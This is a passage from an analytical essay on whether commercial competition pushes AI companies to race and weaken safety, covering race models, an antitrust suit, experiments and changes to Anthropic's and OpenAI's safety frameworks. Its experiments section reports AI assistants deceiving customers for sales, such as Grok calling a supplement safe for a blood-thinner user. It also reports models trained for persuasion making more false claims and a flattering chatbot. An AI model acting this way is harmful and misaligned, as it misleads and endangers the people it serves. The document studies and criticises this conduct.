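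The bottom row makes any future slowdown harder to interpret. If two companies slowed down under those conditions, they would be following their commercial interests, so their restraint would not be evidence against the strong version of the claim.

Both firms in the table start at the safety threshold. If they have already gone far beyond it, they lose more by pausing, because safety takes longer to catch up and their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. With a hazard of 0.2, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the two firms would pause for up to about 1.6 periods, but would keep racing if safety needed longer than that to catch up. Firms lose less by waiting when safety research is faster. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1.

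### What rivals cannot see

AI companies have models that they have not released, and rivals may learn of them late. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag of L periods between developing a capability and deploying it. Profits, danger and rivals' knowledge all depend on what firms have deployed. A firm that breaks away from a joint slowdown can race unseen for L periods and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The lead remains once its rival finds out and starts racing too, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

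With the invented values above and a hazard of 0.2, firms can sustain joint pacing if the lag is no more than about 4.6 periods. With a hazard of 0.12, just above the first cutoff, the lag can be no more than 0.7 periods. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is just large enough for firms to prefer pacing. It makes no difference when the hazard is below 0.1, because firms would race anyway, or above 0.25, because pacing can last however long the lag is.

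Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests frontier models, track their unreleased models. Amodei's commitment to admit outside evaluators could then both reassure the public and let rivals learn sooner if Anthropic sped up. The second effect depends on what the evaluators are allowed to tell rivals.

More transparency can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster if trust is low enough, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make it harder to get firms to stop early, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first.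 Even faster detection makes immediate stopping possible again.

### How much the commercial contest speeds up the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. Gan's model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. When they race, they spend 50% and the period lasts 18 months. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

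The 75% figure, the 18 months and the number of companies are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% share, and assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that half of the industry's final value goes to whoever wins the contest for commercial leadership, and that companies discount the future by 0.25% a month. The model calculates the 69 months and the 6% from these inputs, and neither is a forecast.

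A company in the model accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by enough. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to offset a month's discounting. A company deciding alone needs three times as much, 0.0075, because a disaster would destroy the value of all three companies and the company counts only its own loss. The contest raises the required reduction by another 0.075, to 0.0825, which is 33 times the reduction needed under the common rule. In Gan's model, a company that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the contest, instead of one in three.

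The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk depends on which of the two causes one removes first. Without the contest, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common-rule level. If companies instead took full account of the danger their own research adds but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%, and the contest would account for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other, so neither order is the right one.

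| Assumed chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These shares are less informative than they look because Gan has no measurement of how much a lead is worth. Gan sets that value so that the companies choose the 50% research share assumed at the start, so the contest accounts for whatever the other causes leave unexplained. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, the method fails, because the companies would spend more than 50% on research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. A race at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind, but the surveys show how much the results depend on the assumed 75% chance.

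Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. Because either of them can still cause a disaster, the overall risk falls only to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. Gan's formulas imply that the restrained company's chance of winning the contest falls from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even allowing for its better odds of survival, while each rival's roughly doubles. If all three followed the rule, each company's payoff would more than triple.

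This supports the argument that a company which slows down alone mostly helps its rivals, but it does not show that slowing down alone is pointless. If the 75% figure is right, an 18-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe is enormous, and it would be worth far more to people outside the company than a fifth of one company's value.

Requiring companies to do more safety research would reduce the risk without slowing them down. If each of the three companies had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, it would put the remaining 75% into capabilities. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if the same requirement came with a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary safety pledge that does not limit speed. But if every company published its capability findings immediately, none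 could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace expected under a common rule. Gan concedes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would also read what they publish.

### A lawsuit against slowing down together

Without a law, companies that wanted a common rule would have to agree on one, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits anticompetitive agreements. An alliance of technology companies to share safety practices and sensitive information could violate it, according to a ProMarket article.

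On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They built the complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

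According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" but not to a company slowing down by itself. They cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In the race models, that pressure is why companies need to act together, but the plaintiffs use the statement as evidence that companies were already starting to coordinate.

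If their reading is right, the law allows the kind of restraint that, in Gan's model, does the least good and harms the restrained company most, and forbids the kind that would leave all three companies better off. But an agreement that benefits the companies may not benefit the public. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argues that leaving safety to self-serving private agreements between powerful companies is dangerous. Rivals who meet to discuss speed could also discuss prices. Gan's model leaves out prices and benefits to customers, and Gan accepts that it cannot show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

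In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves jointly without an agreement because each watches the other and would start racing if the other did. Companies that slowed down this way without discussing it would have a stronger antitrust defence than companies that had discussed it. But they would have to see each other's unreleased models soon enough to respond, and arranging to share that information could itself raise antitrust questions.

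The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, but the Trump administration has so far dismissed the request, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the two requests fit together because each is a way to bind every competitor. But companies that wanted to keep newcomers out might make the same requests. The details of the rules they ask for would be better evidence of their motives. A limit on the largest training runs would mostly restrict the companies now asking for it, whereas an expensive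 licence would mostly burden smaller ones.

Antitrust law may also be a smaller obstacle than the companies suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of some joint research and standard-setting instead of treating it as automatically illegal. If companies have such routes and do not use them, it becomes more likely that they fail to slow down because they are reluctant to give up revenue rather than because they fear antitrust law.

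### From a possible mechanism to a common one

In these models, competition alone can make a profit-seeking company race towards a disaster that would ruin it, even when it would prefer that nobody raced. The same company might hold back if the danger were great enough and it could see what its rivals were doing. How often AI companies are in either position depends on the size of the hazard, how much a lead is worth and how long companies can hide their progress. The models cannot show how often this happens, because the economists assume values for these factors or choose values that produce the race they want to explain.

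Observing a race would not settle the matter either, because companies might be racing because the danger is too small to make pacing profitable, because each wrongly expects the others not to slow down, or because their managers do not believe in the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a manager who thinks the hazard is close to zero will race however trustworthy or transparent the rival is, so neither an antitrust waiver nor an outside evaluator in a competitor's office would change that decision.

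## Experiments with people and with AI models under commercial pressure

Economists who model a race have to assume how each company responds to its rivals. Experimenters can instead pay people to play a simplified race and record their choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs.

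### A race between two players

Each player ran an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Unsafe development also earned more points within a round. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

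A winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing all their earnings from the race, while the loser faced no such risk. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

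These rules make a small lead very valuable. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. If one chose unsafe development once, that player would win by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of losing everything would be only 10%, so that player could expect 99.4 points and the other 8.6. The experiment therefore gives a much stronger first-mover advantage than most companies could count on.

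Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk, measured with six gambles, would predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time.

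The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, was unsafe 64% of the time. This may not be a response to risk, since 69% of the group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups. In an analysis that allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance. (One of the figure captions gives the order the wrong way round.)

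In a further search for patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how players responded to a rival's previous move. Among players who had just played safe and were in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

Exploratory findings like this carry less weight than tests of registered predictions. Researchers who have already seen their data can make many comparisons, and about one in twenty will pass the usual test of significance even if there is no real effect. The result also depends on the method. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.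 Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore come from reckless people happening to be paired with each other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but in another the effect could have been chance. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead. A single estimate for all players also points slightly towards more unsafe choices by those in the lead.

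Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. People playing alone for the same prize might have taken just as many risks. The danger also fell entirely on the player who won, whereas in the economists' race models a disaster ruins everyone, and critics of AI companies worry mostly about harm to outsiders. The experiment cannot distinguish people who would gamble with £2 of their own but not with a stranger's health from people who might be more reckless when someone else would be harmed.

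### Assistants with a sales target

A business that builds a product on an AI model usually gives the model standing instructions that customers do not see. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested what happens when those instructions set a commercial goal. They wrote 32 situations in healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, the assistant had a list of products to sell, and the more profitable ones were more likely to harm the customer. The five versions of the instructions ranged from no sales goal to an order to treat revenue as the only measure of success and leave out any caveat that might make the customer hesitate.

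Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and tried to get eight other AI models to behave badly. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 (the assistant protected the customer) to 10 (it fully followed harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden call a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

| Model | Healthcare | Finance | Travel | All five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
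| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 18% | 8% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 28% | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 24% | 18% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 32% | 21% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 38% | 42% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 45% | 28% | 41% |

Petrova and Burden present these as the failure rates under the most extreme instructions. However, they also report that those instructions raised the average score by 504% from 1.08, which would bring it to about 6.5. An average score that high is hard to reconcile with two models that almost never failed and an average failure rate of 22%, so the table may combine several levels of pressure. The ranking of the models is more informative than the exact percentages.

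Some failures were serious. Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Under the mildest sales instructions, it also helped a health influencer promote a "natural insulin alternative" to followers with type 1 diabetes, who would die without insulin.

The paper's title refers to the finding that the models did not become more careful as the possible harm grew. Petrova and Burden rated each situation from 1 for minor harm to 5 for critical harm. None of the eight models behaved significantly better in the more dangerous situations, and five behaved worse, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.48. This is weak evidence about Claude, which behaved well in all the situations and had almost no room to improve. The other models' results are hard to interpret because the dangerous situations may have differed from the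 mild ones in other ways, such as requiring more medical knowledge. Repeating the same conversation and changing only what could go wrong would be a better test.

Claude judged Claude models, which could have biased the scores, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also gave Claude models better scores, by a similar margin, on conversations from related scenarios. Human scores agreed closely with Claude's in a sample of 100 conversations.

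The invented scenarios are a bigger limitation. In one, the most profitable bathroom cleaner was a mixture of bleach, ammonia and hydrochloric acid, which no real shop could sell. The customers were also trying to provoke a failure, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary customers would be harmed. In one of the worst conversations, which involved no commercial pressure, Mistral Large was instructed to put safety first but offered a 19-year-old a fake itinerary and website to hide a trip to Syria from their parents.

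Petrova and Burden tested how a product behaves once a business has given it a sales goal, not how executives decide. The model's developer decides earlier how much to train the model to resist such instructions, and the gap between 0% and 41% suggests that a developer can sell a capable model that does resist. The results don't show whether the developers of the weaker models wanted to save money, were in a hurry or never checked. In Tsoy's model of safety spending, developers spend too little because their business customers keep part of the benefit. Some of these customers might even prefer an AI model that sells whatever they tell it to.

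### Models that compete for customers and votes

A commercial goal can also enter a model through its training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

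When compared on new material, the trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but narrowly. The trained Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time. When El and Zou showed pairs of these pitches to real people, they chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, also 56%.

The trained models also made more false claims, even though their instructions told them to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked each text for problems:

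| Problem | Model | Before training | After training (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| Misleading sales claims | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| Election disinformation | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Social media disinformation | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

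The paper's abstract makes the trade-off sound neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%. Its election figures combine votes won by Llama with disinformation written by Qwen. The 14% rise amounts to only about three extra misleading pitches in a thousand. Qwen's misleading claims rose by more than that while its sales barely changed, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

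El and Zou show that a company could end up with a less honest product without anyone choosing dishonesty. A manager who asks only for pitches that sell better may also get some extra false ones. The important question for the claim about commercial value is then whether the company measures this problem and, if it does, how it responds.

### Whether buyers reward safety

In a "race to the top", companies win customers by being safer. Few experiments could test whether this happens, and most of them ask people what they would do with an imaginary product.

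The most encouraging results come from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which tested a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy. In the first two experiments, with 128 and 232 people recruited mostly through social media, the label raised people's intention to use a fictional hiring system by 1.1 to 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, with a more representative sample of 846 people, mostly in the UK, the gain was only about half a point, which is still large enough to interest companies selling AI systems. People who had seen a certified system also trusted an uncertified one less, so certification could put pressure on rivals.

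However, the participants were responding to a label and had no way to tell whether the system deserved it. If getting the label costs less than making a system safe, companies have a reason to buy the label instead. In the third experiment, participants also read that the unlabelled system had not received certification, which real companies rarely announce. None of the systems had a price, and participants imagined themselves as job applicants, who don't choose an employer's software.

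Jennifer Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, measured how much people would pay for privacy, though not for safety in general. She asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. But only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% did not know whether their assistant used their conversations for training.

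Trust did not match market share either. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%.

People may pay about as much for a clear guarantee as it is worth to them. Participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) bid for a label that ruled out any leak of their data, and the average bid was close to the theoretical best. Real certificates can rarely offer such a complete guarantee.

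There is even less evidence on business buyers, although CNAS expects them to demand safer products than consumers do. Supply Chain Dive reports a survey of 1,169 business decision-makers, most of whom said their companies had stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology. More than two thirds would pay extra for AI features, but only if the seller could show value or productivity gains. The survey results don't show what they would pay for safety.

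Users sometimes prefer the more harmful product. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or criticised them. People who talked to the flattering version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The difference in willingness to use it again was also 13% in an experiment where 804 people read about invented conflicts. Companies that run similar tests of what users like would see a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

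The choice was between two extremes, though. In the live experiment, the critical version had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A tactful version that considered both sides might have been as popular as the flattering one, and a company could then fix the problem without losing many users. The participants also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they came back.

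Warning users that a chatbot might flatter them had little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues gave 2,610 people a flattering chatbot and showed some of them a warning above the chat. A notice that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. A warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust and their intention to return. Intention to return fell by 0.15 standard deviations, which means about 44% of the warned group would score above the unwarned group's median, instead of 50%. The warning did not reliably make people feel less in the right or more willing to make amends. If this holds for other flaws, a company that discloses them would lose few customers and have little commercial reason to fix them.

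These studies mostly concern risks to the buyer, who has a selfish reason to care. The flattery experiments are an exception, because flattery also harms the person the user never apologises to, and users in those experiments leaned towards the worse, more flattering product. None of the experiments tested whether customers would pay extra to protect strangers from harms such as a cyberattack by someone else using the same model.

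### What would have to hold in a boardroom

The race experiment tells us about company boards only if directors respond to a rival much as strangers do when playing for £2. Earlier contest experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han give some reason to think they might, because people took more risks when the winner took more of the prize. But directors decide as a group, over weeks or months, with lawyers advising them and their reputations at stake. They also have options the players lacked, such as negotiating with the rival or asking the government for a rule that binds both.

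The players saw their rival's choice after every round, but a board may not learn for months that a competitor has skipped a test. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays can matter a great deal. If directors assume the worst about what they cannot see, competition could push them harder than it pushed the players, though it could push them less if they assume the competitor is being careful.

The product experiments apply to companies' decisions about deploying AI only if managers know about a failure before release, could fix it at a reasonable cost, and decide against it because of the revenue. Petrova and Burden provide some evidence that a fix is possible, but none about what managers knew or what the fix would cost.

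In *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, Larsen describes an experiment with real managers. Those who read about AI regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy and discrimination, and became less inclined to adopt AI. This fits the conditional version of the claim, that companies take more care when the law gives them a reason to. But these managers were deciding whether to use AI in their businesses, whereas a board deciding whether to release a model has far more revenue to lose by waiting.

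A closer test would have experienced managers decide in groups whether to release a product, with a large bonus for releasing first. Only some groups would have a rival. A failure would take money from a charity instead of from the managers. If the groups with a rival released sooner and cost the charity more, that would be good evidence that competition makes people accept harm to outsiders, at least for the sums researchers can afford to pay.

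## Company safety promises, research and disclosures compared

Nobody has run an experiment like that on AI company directors, but the companies have stated in writing what they would do if a model proved dangerous. Outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies did later.

### What a safety framework commits a company to

In its safety framework, a company usually sets a threshold for each dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises to have suitable safeguards ready before releasing a model that crosses one. Some safeguards stop users from misusing the model, and others stop thieves from copying its weights (its trained parameters).

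The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 was unusually detailed. Anthropic promised a preliminary check of each model, and a thorough assessment if the model was much more capable than the last one assessed or if six months of improvements had built up. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons needed protection against persistent misuse. It also needed security that could keep out criminals and other hackers without government backing. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

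If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't good enough, it had to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was adequate. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to go that far. When several temporary measures met the safety standard, it would choose the one that affected customers' experience least. On paper, then, commercial concerns counted only after safety.

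Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decided whether the company had met its own standard. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but no outsider could overrule them.

The law now gives companies' safety promises some force. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Both laws let the companies decide most of what the frameworks contain. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies and alleged violations of them. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If companies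 respond only to penalties that exceed the gain, as in the conditional version of the claim, a fine of that size will rarely delay a release, although the publicity might.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

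On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Situation | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
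|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a dangerous model | Use equivalent temporary measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | No general duty to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | The same | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals can show that catastrophic risk is contained | The same | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
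| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to act | No duty to delay, but Anthropic must publish its reasoning if it uses rivals' risks to justify going ahead |

The two remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

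The last row shows that Anthropic's 2025 policy already contained an exception, in a footnote, but Anthropic could use it only if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Otherwise it had to be careful even if it knew nothing about its rivals. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are being careful, so it doesn't have to delay if it knows nothing about them. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. The policy also doesn't require a delay in the situation critics fear most, a race in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

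Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have required a slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

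The old policy was also weak in practice because Anthropic had never specified safeguards for the most dangerous models it foresaw, such as one that could help a government's weapons programme. It had only promised to add them later. In 2026 it decided that lists of required controls were too rigid, and it now expects a developer to make a convincing argument that the model is safe. This allows for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken a promise.

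Critics blame the incentives. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic is only the most striking case. He thinks the companies helped create the race by resisting laws that would have bound everyone. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would drop their safety commitments once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

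Gallagher also objects that, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. This left the company's more detailed promises voluntary. Anthropic says it wants the voluntary policy to focus on the worst risks instead of covering every legal duty. Whatever the motive, this complicates the conditional version of the claim. If companies keep the promises that a court can enforce, they also have a reason to make those promises as limited as the law allows.

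OpenAI and Google tied their safeguards to rivals' behaviour before Anthropic did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than that rival. Google was vaguer, warning in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI's condition is stricter, but being more protective than a rival provides little safety if that rival has hardly any safeguards.

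### Did money win, or did Anthropic replace an unworkable rule?

The race models partly support Anthropic's explanation. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can pace themselves together because each is ready to speed up if the other does. A promise to be as careful as one's rivals could therefore achieve more than an unconditional promise to be careful. But rivals have to be able to see whether the conditions are met. Anthropic requires strong evidence about every close competitor, so one secretive company could prevent Anthropic's promise from ever taking effect.

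Karnofsky's explanation fits both interpretations. A rule that tempts staff to misread their own test results is a bad rule, but much of the temptation came from how expensive a pause would have been. A developer with no investors might have been less tempted, although it too would have worried about falling behind.

The promises Anthropic kept are also ambiguous evidence. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. These protections are expensive, so the company has not dropped every promise that costs money, contrary to what the strong version predicts. But good security also protects its trade secrets. The new policy adds a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review of some reports. These commitments are useful to the public and cost far less than a pause, so a company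 that put revenue first could have accepted them too.

Not every loosened promise is suspicious, because some changes have practical reasons. In October 2024 Anthropic extended one of the intervals that triggered a thorough assessment from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to focus on frequent testing. The change probably saved little money compared with dropping a duty to pause.

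Internal records from before February 2026 would be the best evidence of why Anthropic changed its policy. If they showed that managers expected a particular model to cross a threshold before its safeguards were ready, estimated the sales a pause would lose, and then asked for a new policy, that would strongly suggest that commercial value outweighed safety. Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing if safety staff had proposed the change when no pause was expected. The records should also show why the 2025 exception for careless rivals was not enough, since it dealt with the same problem without giving up the general duty to pause. Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about any change to the policy, so there may be a record of whether the trustees objected.

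Anthropic's 2026 policy should produce some new evidence. If Anthropic thinks AI is creating high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its rivals are creating risks anyway, it must publish a report comparing its safeguards with theirs. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals played a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report.

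Outsiders could then check whether the rivals' safeguards were really weaker, and whether Anthropic became more careful when its rivals did. A company that had only replaced an unworkable rule should slow down once its rivals agreed to, while one that put revenue first would be more likely to find a new reason to continue. The reports alone will not settle this, because Anthropic can leave out commercial secrets and need not include its sales forecasts. An outside review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

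Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times between April and July 2026. The July version still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Those commitments may soon matter, because Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could imminently reach the point at which AI dramatically accelerates AI research.

### Disputed releases at OpenAI, Google and xAI

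OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was OpenAI's most advanced coding model at the time and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleges that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, the company acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

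According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, a safeguard that depends on an ability the company cannot measure may never take effect. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this problem by assuming that a model had crossed a threshold unless tests showed otherwise. OpenAI could have made the same assumption and either added the safeguards or released the model later. Gallagher doesn't estimate what that would have cost, and gives no evidence that anyone at OpenAI chose the narrower interpretation to save money. OpenAI judged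 its own compliance, and no independent body could settle the question before the release.

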